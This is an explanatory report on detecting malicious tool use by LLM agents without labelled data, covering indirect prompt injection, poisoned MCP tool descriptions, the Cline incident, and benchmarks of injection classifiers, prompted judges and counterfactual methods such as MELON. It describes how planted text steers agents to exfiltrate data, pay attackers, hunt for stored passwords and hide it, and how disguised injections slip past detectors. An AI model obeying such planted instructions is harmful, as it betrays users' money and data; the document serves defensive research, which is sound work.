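# Detecting malicious tool use by LLM agents without task-specific labels

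## How agents are attacked through their tools, and what a guard can see

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent connects such a model to software functions, called tools, which let it take actions such as reading a file, searching a mailbox, sending an email or moving money. A tool call is a request by the agent to run a named function with given arguments. Malicious tool use happens when somebody other than the user steers those calls, usually by placing text where the agent will read it. The agent works with the user's permissions, so the bank or the mail server receives a steered call in the same form as any other.

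A detector has to find these calls, or the text that caused them, among a much larger number of ordinary ones. The standard way to build a detector is to train a classifier on many examples that people have labeled benign or malicious. No such dataset exists for most agents, so researchers have looked for methods that don't need one.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle, which He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, set out formally. Call the user's task T. At step t the agent's context is

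Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁),

that is, the task, every action so far and everything that came back. The model samples its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context: Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ). An action can hold some text and one or more tool calls. The surrounding software runs the calls, and whatever they return, the tool output, becomes Oₜ and joins the context for the next step. When the model produces an action with no tool call in it, the loop stops and the user gets an answer.

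For example, a user might ask a banking agent to pay the bill in a file. The agent first calls a file reader, whose output is the text of the bill, including a supplier, an amount and an account number. It then calls the payment function with those details as arguments, receives the bank's confirmation as a second output, and tells the user that it has paid. The recorded sequence of calls, arguments and outputs is the trace of the session.

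In the formula, the user's task and the file's contents are in the same context, which is a problem because current models do not perfectly separate instructions from data. The agent also cannot ignore the file, because it needs the account number from the file to make the payment.

### Text planted in what the agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. The attack is indirect because the attacker never types anything to the agent. He et al. assume that the attacker can tamper only with what tools return, and not with the user's message, the operator's standing instructions or the model itself.

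Suppose an attacker has inserted text into the bill file. In variant A, the text is disguised as an administrative requirement and causes the agent to make one extra call, which emails the user's account data to a stranger. The agent then pays the bill as asked. In variant B, the text is disguised as a notice about bank details. The agent makes exactly the calls the user expected, one to read the file and one to pay, but the payment call contains the attacker's account number.

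Variant A adds a call, and variant B alters an argument. He et al. make nearly the same distinction between "control flow-based" attacks, whose goal needs tools that the user's task does not, and "data flow-based" attacks, whose goal needs no extra tools. The two classifications differ when an attack uses the same payment function to send a second payment to the attacker, which adds a call but needs no new tool. He et al. consider attacks on arguments harder to stop in general. An operator could defeat variant A by withholding the email tool from a session that only has to pay a bill, but this wouldn't stop variant B, which uses only tools that the task needs.

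Variant B can also become invoice fraud, which no search for planted instructions can catch. If the attacker forges the whole bill, so that the false account number is the only one in the file, an agent that pays it has done what the user asked. He and colleagues exclude such cases from their defence because an attacker who can completely determine the critical argument by modifying content the user has authorised does not need to steer the agent.

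Some live websites contain planted text meant to get agents to make payments. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python package. Text invisible to human visitors presented a small payment as a routine step towards getting a licence key. Zscaler tested an agent with browsing and payment tools in a sandbox, with no real money and no spending limit, using 26 different models. Four of them made the payment. It is unclear whether the site ever fooled an agent in real use. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects it came from earlier attacks.

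### Poisoned tools

An agent needs a description of a tool before it can call it, and that description is also text in the model's context. Agents now get many of these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for finding and calling tools that developers host on MCP servers. When an agent's software connects to a server, it requests the list of tools and adds their descriptions to the model's context. Whoever controls the server can therefore influence the model before the agent calls any tool, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out.

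Tool poisoning is an attack that hides instructions or false claims in a tool's description or behaviour. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned descriptions in *Think Twice Before You Act* and give a banking example. A user asks for a transfer between two accounts, but an attacker has doctored the description of a backup tool, which causes the agent to send account information out through a legitimate email tool. The agent never calls the backup tool, so a defender who blames the email tool will miss the poisoned one. A poisoned description also stays in the context at every step, whereas text in a file enters only once the agent opens the file.

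Shi and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. They poisoned about 40% of the tools, choosing rarely used ones, and targeted frequently used sensitive functions such as payments. Five existing defences lowered the attacks' success rate, but it remained relatively high. The agents still completed most of their users' tasks, so users would have little reason to suspect an attack.

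A tool that passes vetting at installation can turn malicious later. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) documents an MCP server that offered text formatting and summaries and behaved normally for its first few calls. It then began returning altered tool descriptions, which contained instructions for the agent to look for stored passwords and keys and hide the activity. On 10 August 2026, a single GitHub account opened 23 pull requests within 74 minutes, proposing to add the server or its files to unrelated software projects. None of the projects had merged the change when Fogel reviewed them, and there are no known victims.

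Malicious behaviour inside a tool's code is even harder to see from the agent's side. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported, a developer added malicious code to "postmark-mcp", a package that copied the name of an official library for sending email. According to the security firm Koi, every version from then on silently copied each email to the developer's own server. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. An agent using it would have made a proper call, with the right recipient and text, while the copying took place inside the tool's code. A guard that inspects calls and outputs would find no sign of the attack. Scanning the code is the obvious remedy, but it currently works poorly. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran existing scanners on thousands of malicious tools they had generated and found high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms.

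### An injection flaw with consequences

The best-documented incident involves Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), in December 2025 the company set up an automated workflow in which Claude read every new issue on Cline's public code repository and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue containing instructions for Claude and, from there, reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

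Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program, and left the exposed token active. On 17 February a third party used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of the program, which stayed up for about eight hours.

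The harm was small. The package installed a second, legitimate open-source program on users' machines, and Cline found no malicious code and no stolen user data. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the publication to the flaw Khan had disclosed. Cline confirms which token the intruder used, but its post-mortem does not explain how the intruder obtained it. In this kind of attack, the agent's part ends once it has run a shell command and the damage appears later in a different system, so the timing of a defender's checks matters as much as what they cover.

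### Where a guard can stand

A guard is a separate model or program that inspects tool outputs, tool calls or whole sessions and flags suspected attacks. It can run at three points in the agent's loop.

| Position | What the guard sees | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Screening tool outputs | The returned text, before the agent reads it | Everything that would follow from the text |
| Checking a call before it runs | The function and its arguments, the user's request, earlier outputs | This call; earlier ones have already run |
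| Auditing a finished session | The whole trace | Nothing in that session; it can limit the damage and protect later sessions |

Screening tool outputs comes earliest and can prevent the most. In the bill example, the guard inspects the planted passage itself, so it can catch the attack whether the passage would have added a call or altered an argument. But the guard has to judge the text without knowing what the agent will do with it. He and colleagues show that an injection phrased as office policy, without the usual telltale commands, got past a published detector. The guard also misses poisoned tool descriptions unless it reads those too. Guidance from Microsoft's incident-response team (Microsoft, June 2026) recommends screening the descriptions and reviewing them again whenever they change.

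A guard that checks the call has firmer evidence, because it sees the action the agent is about to take. In January, Microsoft (2026) described such a check for its Defender security product. Before an agent built in Copilot Studio runs a tool, the software sends Defender the planned parameters, the outputs of earlier steps and the user's context, and Defender allows or blocks the call. In Microsoft's example, an email to an invoice address carries hidden instructions to search a company's internal documents and mail out the results, and Defender blocks the search before it runs. The post gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often Defender decides correctly.

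Variant A is conspicuous because paying a bill doesn't require emailing account data to a stranger. The call in variant B looks legitimate because the function and amount are right and the account number appears in the file, where the attacker put it. Shi and colleagues check, among other things, whether a call's arguments come from the user's request or from earlier tool outputs. This check is sensible against the attacker they consider, who poisons tool descriptions, but the false account number in variant B would pass it because that number comes from a tool output.

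An audit of the finished session can pick up what no single step reveals. Microsoft's June guidance works through a finance agent whose poisoned tool leads it to gather thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to an otherwise normal request. The company had approved the tool, the analyst was allowed to read the invoices, and the receiving server was on the permitted list. Only the combination is odd, and only by comparison with how the agent usually behaves. (As The Hacker News (2026) notes, Microsoft built the example to show a pattern and names no victim.)

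By then the invoices are gone, and so is the money in variant B unless the bank can recall it. An alarm's usefulness at this stage depends on the response, which can go wrong, as it did the week Cline deleted the wrong token.

### What "without task-specific labels" covers

A task-specific label marks an output, call or session from the specific agent, tools and tasks being guarded as benign or malicious. A defender without these labels can still have plenty of other useful information, and "without labels" covers at least four situations.

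- **No training at all.** The defender asks a general-purpose model whether a call serves the user's request, or runs the agent again with the suspect text weakened or removed and compares the calls.
- **Training on harmless data only.** The detector learns what ordinary sessions look like and flags departures. Somebody still has to vouch that the logs are clean, because an attack hidden among them becomes part of what the detector takes for normal.
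- **Labels made automatically.** A program plants attacks in simulated sessions and, since it has a record of where it planted them, marks the sessions without a human reader.
- **Labels borrowed from other data.** People did mark examples, but of other agents or of injection text in general, and the defender relies on the distinction carrying over to the agent at hand.

Real labels are scarce because successful attacks are rare in an agent's logs, and even attempts are rare where anyone has looked. In April 2026 Google reported a search for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Most results of a naive search were harmless research papers, blog posts and security articles that discuss injections. Google's team needed pattern matching, then a pass by its Gemini model, then human review to get findings it trusted.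 These were largely pranks, attempts to influence search rankings and notices meant to keep AI systems away, with a small number of mostly crude attempts at data theft. However, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

The scan covered web pages rather than agent sessions, and the archive leaves out most social media, so the scan is weak evidence of how often anyone attacks a given company's agent. It does show how much work labelling takes, since three stages of filtering, the last of them manual, yielded a modest set of mostly unsophisticated examples.

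Labels also become outdated. Hu and colleagues count more than 20,000 tools on one distribution platform about a year after its launch, and more than 934,000 on another within several months, so a labelled collection built around older tools covers a shrinking share of what agents use. If a reviewer labels a tool like the one Fogel describes "benign", the label is wrong a few calls later. Attackers also change their wording, some of them in direct response to the guard. A study by He and colleagues found that many defences stopped nearly all of the familiar attacks that openly tell the model to drop its instructions, but gave limited protection against text disguised as part of a routine workflow.

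### Counting errors

Suppose a guard checks 100 tool calls, of which 10 are attacks and 90 are harmless. It flags 8 of the attacks and 9 of the harmless calls.

The guard's true-positive rate, the share of attacks it flags, is 80% (8 of 10). Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 10% (9 of 90). Its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is about 47% (8 of 17). Prevalence, the share of all items that are attacks, is 10% here. Prevalence is far lower in real logs, and precision falls with it even if the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same.

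Many guards produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. AUROC evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Two further measures describe the agent and the guard together. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. If the guard blocks the 8 calls it caught, and the bank rejects one of the 2 it missed, the rate is 1 in 10. A low rate can come from a good guard or from a model that ignores planted text, and 22 of the 26 models in Zscaler's test made no payment. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the guard in place, and it falls when false alarms block ordinary work.

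All of these figures depend on what the evaluator counts as one item. Suppose the agent reads the planted passage in the bill, ignores it and pays the right account. The tool output contains an attack, but every call is harmless. An alarm from the guard counts as a hit if the evaluator labels outputs, and as a false positive if the evaluator labels calls.

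## Using a ready-made guard: injection classifiers and prompted judges

A defender without labels, logs or time to train a model can still install a guard built by someone else. One option is an injection classifier, a small model that scores how much a piece of text resembles an attack. The other is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that is asked a question in plain English, such as whether a tool call serves the user's request. A defender who installs a classifier assumes that the attacks its developers collected resemble the ones the agent will meet, while one who uses a judge relies on the choice of model and question.

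### Classifiers that score text

Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It reads up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a defender has to split longer tool outputs and scan each piece. The classifier gives each piece a score and labels it benign or malicious. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines "malicious" narrowly, as text that explicitly tries to override instructions the model already has. An earlier version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". The planted text in the bill example is disguised as an administrative requirement (variant A) or a notice about bank details (variant B). Neither variant openly overrides existing instructions, so both fall outside the model card's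 definition of malicious.

The larger model takes 92 milliseconds per classification on a data-centre graphics chip, and the smaller takes 19. On a private benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safety rules, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective that discourages the model from fitting its harmless examples too closely.

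PIGuard addresses a different weakness, which is that many classifiers learn to treat certain words as signs of an attack. They flag, for example, a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024) introduced PIGuard under the name *InjecGuard* and collected 339 harmless sentences containing such trigger words. Four open classifiers each got fewer than 60% of the sentences right, and three of them got fewer than 6%.

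Li and Liu's remedy, now called *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), starts with an ordinary classifier trained on 61,089 harmless samples and 15,666 injections. They then feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flags reveals a bias. A language model writes 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens, and they add these to the training data and retrain from scratch. Accuracy on the test sentences containing trigger words rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the classifier also caught slightly more attacks than before. It caught 77.4% of attacks, compared with 79.1% for GPT-4o when Li and Liu prompted it as a judge, and took 15 milliseconds per input, while GPT-4o took almost eight seconds. Some of the attacks in that test came from BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions.

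### Judges that answer a question

A judge can check the tool output, the tool call or the whole trace. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) checks the tool output before the agent reads it. It asks an off-the-shelf model to say whether the output contains an injected prompt and, if so, to copy out the passage. A short program then deletes that passage and passes the rest to the agent. Since the model's copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, the program looks for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them. In the paper's example, a user asks a banking agent to make a payment based on the latest transaction, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the transaction history. After the guard removes the instruction, the agent can continue with the payment.

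On AgentDojo's 629 attack scenarios, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, PromptArmor flagged 0.56% of harmless tool outputs and missed 0.13% of injected ones. The attack success rate fell from 54.5% to zero, and the agent completed more of its users' tasks under attack (72.0%, up from 64.3%). The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, so a model that often obeyed planted instructions could recognise nearly all of them when asked to look for them. The choice of judge matters a lot, though, and with the older GPT-3.5, PromptArmor flagged 11.2% of harmless outputs and missed 15.7% of injected ones. Shi, Zhu and colleagues also found that naively worded prompts made the defence ineffective. PromptArmor requires at least one call to a general-purpose model for every tool output.

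AlignmentCheck is a prompted judge that reads the agent's trace. It is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source collection of guards. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection as in production use at Meta but calls AlignmentCheck "still experimental". The judge's prompt contains a few worked examples, the user's stated objective and the trace, including the agent's reasoning. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* explains that the judge compares the agent's actions with the objective and looks for signs that the goal has changed. It returns an observation, a short line of reasoning and a true-or-false conclusion, which the software turns into a score and a decision to let the agent continue or to call in a human.

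In Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial*, an agent books an appointment and sends a confirmation email, as the user asked, but then tries to attach a malicious file. AlignmentCheck gives the trace the maximum score and flags it for human review. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, identifies the judging model as Llama 4 Maverick and reports 83% detection at a 2.5% false-positive rate on a proprietary dataset. A model that large is expensive to run, and the trace it has to process grows with every step of the session.

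OpenAI's Guardrails software checks each tool call before it runs and then checks what the tool returns. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Tokyo. The software stops the agent's attempt to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, and it also stops a weather result that includes the user's bank balance. The judge reports the user's goal, the action, an observation and a confidence between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when the confidence exceeds a threshold that the defender sets (0.7 in the example configuration). It does not flag reasonable steps towards the user's goal, even clumsy ones.

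With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, a check takes a median of about 1.5 seconds. OpenAI reports that this model caught 98.6% of the bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate, on 1,000 synthetic traces of which half were bad. In the one bad case it describes, which is blatant, an agent asked to schedule a meeting also looks up the user's bank accounts. Even so, the smallest model tested, GPT-4.1 nano, caught none of the bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate despite an AUROC of 0.943, a failure that a defender choosing a judge by AUROC alone could easily miss.

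### The two bill attacks before a judge

Any judge that is given the agent's tool calls should catch variant A easily. The email to a stranger is an unrelated function call, which is the first item on OpenAI's list of what to flag, and AlignmentCheck would compare it with the user's objective of paying a bill. PromptArmor runs earlier and checks only the file, but a request to send account data somewhere is unusual in a bill.

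Variant B is much harder to detect because the user expects a payment, and under OpenAI's instructions, the judge should pass related actions that help the user's goal. AlignmentCheck has the whole trace, so a model that compared the bill with the notice could find that their account numbers differ. But the judge checks for departures from the user's objective, and a payment for the bill matches that objective.

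PromptArmor probably has the best chance here, because it inspects the notice itself, and deleting the notice would leave only the genuine account number. But suppliers do change banks. Deleting every such notice will sometimes send money to a closed account, and keeping them all will sometimes send it to a thief. The judge can't tell from the file alone whether a notice is genuine, so defending against variant B requires a second source for the account number, such as the company's own supplier records.

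### Fifteen classifiers and two judges on real tool outputs

All the accuracy figures so far come from the guards' own developers. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) independently tested fifteen classifiers and two judges on the kind of text a guard inside an agent has to screen. That text is mostly records, lists and confirmation messages, and looks little like the prompts developers usually test on.

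Liu needed harmless tool outputs that nobody had to label. AgentDojo comes with a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model, in an environment with no planted injections, and kept what the tools returned. This gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks, all harmless by construction. The same procedure gave another 1,533 on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

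To produce injected outputs, Liu placed AgentDojo's stock attacks in the environment, replayed the same calls and labelled an output as containing the attack if it differed from the clean replay. Liu had first tried searching for the attack's wording, but AgentDojo re-wraps text when it formats tool outputs, so the search marked every output carrying one of the attacks as harmless. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu took instructions from InjecAgent, a separate attack collection, and appended them to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. BIPIA was the third test.

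The table gives the results in percent. A task counts as blocked if the guard, at its default threshold, flags at least one of the task's harmless outputs. The detection columns use a stricter threshold, set separately for each guard and benchmark so that the guard flags 1% of harmless items. Liu set these thresholds on the test data, which slightly inflates the detection results, since a real defender has to fix the threshold in advance.

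| Guard | AgentDojo: harmless tasks blocked | AgentDojo: attacks caught | τ-bench: harmless tasks blocked | τ-bench: attacks caught | BIPIA: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 82.2 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 17.5 | 72.2 | 67.7 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 3.1 | 61.1 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
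| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 60.9 | 0.0 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | not reported | 57.4 | 9.0 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Judge: Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 55.3 | 9.6 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
| TestSavant | 10.3 | 27.8 | 3.4 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 97.9 | 23.4 | 99.6 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| Sentinel v2 | 7.2 | 20.8 | 1.2 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 28.9 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 53.6 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
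| ProtectAI v2-small | 34.0 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 59.8 | 2.1 | 20.9 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 80.3 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

PIGuard leads on BIPIA with 95.1% but catches only 2.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. At its default threshold it catches 73.1% of them, but also flags a fifth of the harmless outputs in the same test. One of its false alarms, with a score of 1.00, was a tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. An AgentDojo task involves three or four tool outputs on average, and each can trigger a false alarm, so PIGuard would block 59.8% of harmless tasks.

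A team choosing its guard by BIPIA score would therefore have picked one of the worst for an agent like AgentDojo's. Liu compares the benchmarks' rankings of the classifiers using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. It is 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and even between the two agent benchmarks it is only 0.28, which could be chance with fifteen classifiers.

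False alarms are more predictable, with the classifiers ranking in a similar order by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks (rank correlation 0.67). But false-positive rates on ordinary prose don't predict those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flags 1.2% of business emails and 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. Shi, Zhu and colleagues had measured a similar rate, 28.4%, for a ProtectAI classifier on the same benchmark.

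Prompt Guard 2's detection rate drops less than that of most guards, but it also falls well short of its developer's figure. The larger model detects 97.5% of jailbreaks in the developer's evaluation, but at the same false-positive rate it detects 69.4% of attacks on AgentDojo, 57.9% on τ-bench and 10.4% on BIPIA.

### Why the form of the training data matters

Liu found that PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (whole emails, tables and code answers), some with attacks and some without. The attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were not among them, and training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is standard practice. But the attacks in both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of document, so the 95.1% mostly measures how well PIGuard handles the kind of material it was trained on.

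Memorizing attack strings doesn't seem to explain PIGuard's results. Its training data includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short standalone prompts, never inside a tool's output. When Liu planted the attacks in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those carrying one it hadn't, so having seen the attacks before didn't help it detect them there.

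Horizon-Labs, by contrast, was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. It leads on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no text from any of the test attacks in the five datasets that supply those examples. Liu concludes that a classifier works on inputs whose form resembles that of its training inputs, and that overlap in the attack strings matters much less.

The PIGuard comparison is good evidence that memorised strings don't help, although only nine attacks were new to PIGuard. The evidence that training on agent-style inputs makes a classifier good is weaker, because Horizon-Labs is also newer and larger than PIGuard, and only these two classifiers publish enough data to audit. Prompt Guard 2 also catches more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks, even though its model card mentions no training on tool outputs. A defender can reasonably prefer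 a guard trained on tool outputs, but should still test it.

Reformatting the input is easy but helps only partly. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. But at the strict threshold, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

### What the judges missed

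Liu's judges were two small general-purpose models with seven and eight billion parameters. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and returned yes or no for whether the output contained text meant to push the assistant beyond that request. They caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, more than most of the classifiers but less than the best ones. The Llama judge's 55.3% on AgentDojo is very uncertain (95% interval: 27% to 75%) because a few harmless outputs with high scores make the strict threshold unstable.

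This is far below PromptArmor's near-perfect result on the same benchmark. The difference in models is the most likely reason, since GPT-4.1 is much more capable than either of Liu's judges, and Shi, Zhu and colleagues found that larger judges generally did better. The wording of the prompts probably matters too. Liu's prompt is about actions, and it exempts everyday requests between people. That exemption seems to cover variant B, where the planted text is disguised as a supplier's notice.

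The Qwen judge's detection rate varied widely across BIPIA's attack categories. It caught 69% and 61% of the injections in the two groups of code attacks, but 1% of those that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for instance by making it reply in an encoded form. Liu did not try other prompts, so we don't know how much a better one would narrow that gap. Apart from PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, no guard caught more than 39% of the injections that give the assistant an unrelated, harmless task. Such misses matter less to a defender mainly worried about stolen money than to one who needs the agent's answers to be right.

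Telling a small classifier what the user wants can make it flag more harmless outputs. Sheltron can accept the user's request as an extra input, but when Liu supplied it, Sheltron flagged 69.7% of harmless τ-bench outputs, up from 4.4%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the model may never have been trained for it.

### A tool that earns trust first

In all these tests, the attack is somewhere in the text. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where no single message need look suspicious. An agent tries an unfamiliar tool three times and then makes a consequential call. The malicious version of the tool has the same interface as the benign one and behaves plausibly during the trials, doing harm only if the final call contains a particular combination of settings. Yan and colleagues built 1,970 such episodes and matched the malicious ones with harmless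 controls that keep the same task but restore the missing review or safety setting.

In one episode, a document-editing tool first responds normally, then twice reports that a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, no longer matches. The agent then proposes to export a shared document with change tracking and confirmation switched off, while "strict review" and "safe mode" are still on. Each of these details has an innocent explanation. The judge that Yan and colleagues tested gave more weight to the reassuring settings than to the two warnings, and allowed the call.

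Across the benchmark, that judge accepted every call, malicious or harmless. GPT-5.4, given the full record, instead blocked 77.8% of the malicious calls and 80.4% of the harmless ones. This is slightly worse than random guessing, and users would soon switch off a guard that blocks four out of five legitimate actions.

Observing more trial calls helps somewhat. In a separate test with other tools, Yan and colleagues varied the number of trial calls. GPT-5.4 accepted every call after one or two trials, blocked 56% of malicious calls and 29% of harmless ones after three, and did better still after six. The extra trials take time, and a patient attacker can make a tool act harmlessly for longer.

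It is uncertain how far these results carry over to real tools, because the episodes are artificial and the benchmark's software generated the rules that determine whether a call is harmful. A simple classifier trained on word statistics from labelled episodes missed only 10.1% of malicious calls and rejected 23.4% of harmless ones. The record therefore contains usable evidence, and the judges failed because they didn't pick out the details that mattered. The classifier may also have picked up regularities in how the benchmark was made, which real attacks would not share. The best version of Yan and colleagues' own detector missed 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones, but it needs labelled episodes, which a defender in this position lacks.

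The closest real case so far is the MCP server Fogel documented, which turned malicious after a few normal calls. It was less subtle because it eventually returned plain instructions to look for passwords, and a guard that read tool descriptions would have had something to detect.

### The case for installing one anyway

Ready-made guards take little compute to run. For an AgentDojo task with three or four tool outputs, the larger Prompt Guard 2 would add about a third of a second if each output fits in its context window. OpenAI's check runs before and after each call and would add around ten seconds if the checks run one after another. A ten-second delay is long for a chat assistant but may be acceptable for an agent that makes payments.

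These guards also don't require changes to the agent. The guard sits between the tools and the model, so a defender can add it to an agent built on a closed commercial model and replace it when a better guard comes out. With a prompted judge, the defender can also switch to a stronger general model when one is released, and can change what the judge looks for by rewriting a paragraph of its prompt.

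Four of the guards, Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and the two Prompt Guard 2 models, each blocked at most 3.1% of harmless tasks on either agent benchmark and caught more than half of the attacks on both. These were stock attacks, and Meta warns that attackers may design new ones to get past its classifier. Still, a guard that adds only a fraction of a second and stops most familiar attacks is worth having, particularly when the alternative is no guard.

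A defender can also use a classifier and a judge together. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a travel agent that opens a poisoned review site. Prompt Guard scans the page and drops it if it finds the usual phrases for overriding instructions. If the page gets through and the agent starts to summarise the user's private conversation for an outside server, AlignmentCheck is meant to stop the agent before it sends the request. The same arrangement suits the banking agent, with a classifier checking every file it opens and a slower judge checking only calls that send money or data.

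A defender can measure a classifier's false alarms without labelled attacks, using only harmless outputs collected by replaying known-good calls to the agent's own tools. Liu's results suggest doing this first when choosing a classifier, because it can rule out within an afternoon a guard like ProtectAI v2, which would have blocked more than two thirds of harmless tasks on both agent benchmarks.

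## Checking whether the agent would have made the call without the outside text

A defender who can run the model extra times can test what a tool call depends on, instead of relying on a classifier or a judge to recognise an attack. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill, the agent should still propose the payment after a guard has toned down the wording of the bill. If the agent proposes to email account data only when one particular passage is in its context, that passage probably caused the call. The test needs no examples of attacks and no access to the model's internals. It also doesn't depend directly on how the attacker phrases the injection, so it has a better chance than a classifier of catching attacks with new wording.

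He and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Let c be a proposed call and Hₜ the agent's context. Let Hₜ⁰ be an imaginary version of that context in which the outside text still supplies facts but no longer steers the agent. The "control effect" of the outside text on the call is

CE(c) = log P(c | Hₜ) − log P(c | Hₜ⁰).

A value near zero means the user's request accounts for the call. If the agent proposes the call with probability 0.9 in the real context and 0.09 in the imaginary one, the value is the natural log of 10, about 2.3, and the outside text is the likely cause.

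Nobody can compute exactly how likely the agent would have been to make the call without the outside text. Providers of commercial models usually don't reveal output probabilities, and no one knows how to remove whatever steers the agent from a text while keeping all its facts. Deleting the text doesn't work either, because legitimate calls can also depend on it. For example, an agent can't pay a bill it can't see. The published methods differ mainly in how they get around these problems.

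### Hiding the task: MELON

*MELON* (2025) hides the user's task from the agent instead of the outside text. Zhu, Yang and colleagues explain that a successful injection makes the agent's next action nearly independent of the user's request. So if the agent still makes a call when it can't see the task, the task was not the reason for the call.

At each step, MELON runs the agent twice. The original run proceeds as usual. The masked run receives all the tool outputs so far, presented as the contents of one file, and is told to summarise the file and follow any instructions in it instead of doing the user's task. In the masked run, a harmless email produces a summary and no tool calls, while an email with an injection tends to produce the attacker's call. MELON compares the tool calls from the two runs and raises an alarm if any call in one is similar enough to a call in the other.

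The masked run often reaches the attacker's call early because it has no user task to finish first, so MELON keeps a list of the masked run's calls and checks each new call from the original run against the whole list. It measures similarity with text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and uses a similarity threshold of 0.8. For an email it compares only the recipients, and for a payment only the recipient and the amount, because the wording of a message is rarely the same in both runs. When Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's complete responses instead of just the calls, the attack success rate rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

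With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average success rate of four stock attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. The success rate of the most effective one, which is worded as an important message from the user, fell from 51.03% to 0.95%. But the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 80.4% to 68.0%. MELON ends the whole session when it raises an alarm, so the user's task is left unfinished when it catches an attack.

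The result doesn't carry over reliably to other set-ups. With MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, Zhu and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 1.27%, while He and colleagues measured 10.46%. The two groups used different sets of attacks, but MELON also did worse in the later test on both attacks they had in common.

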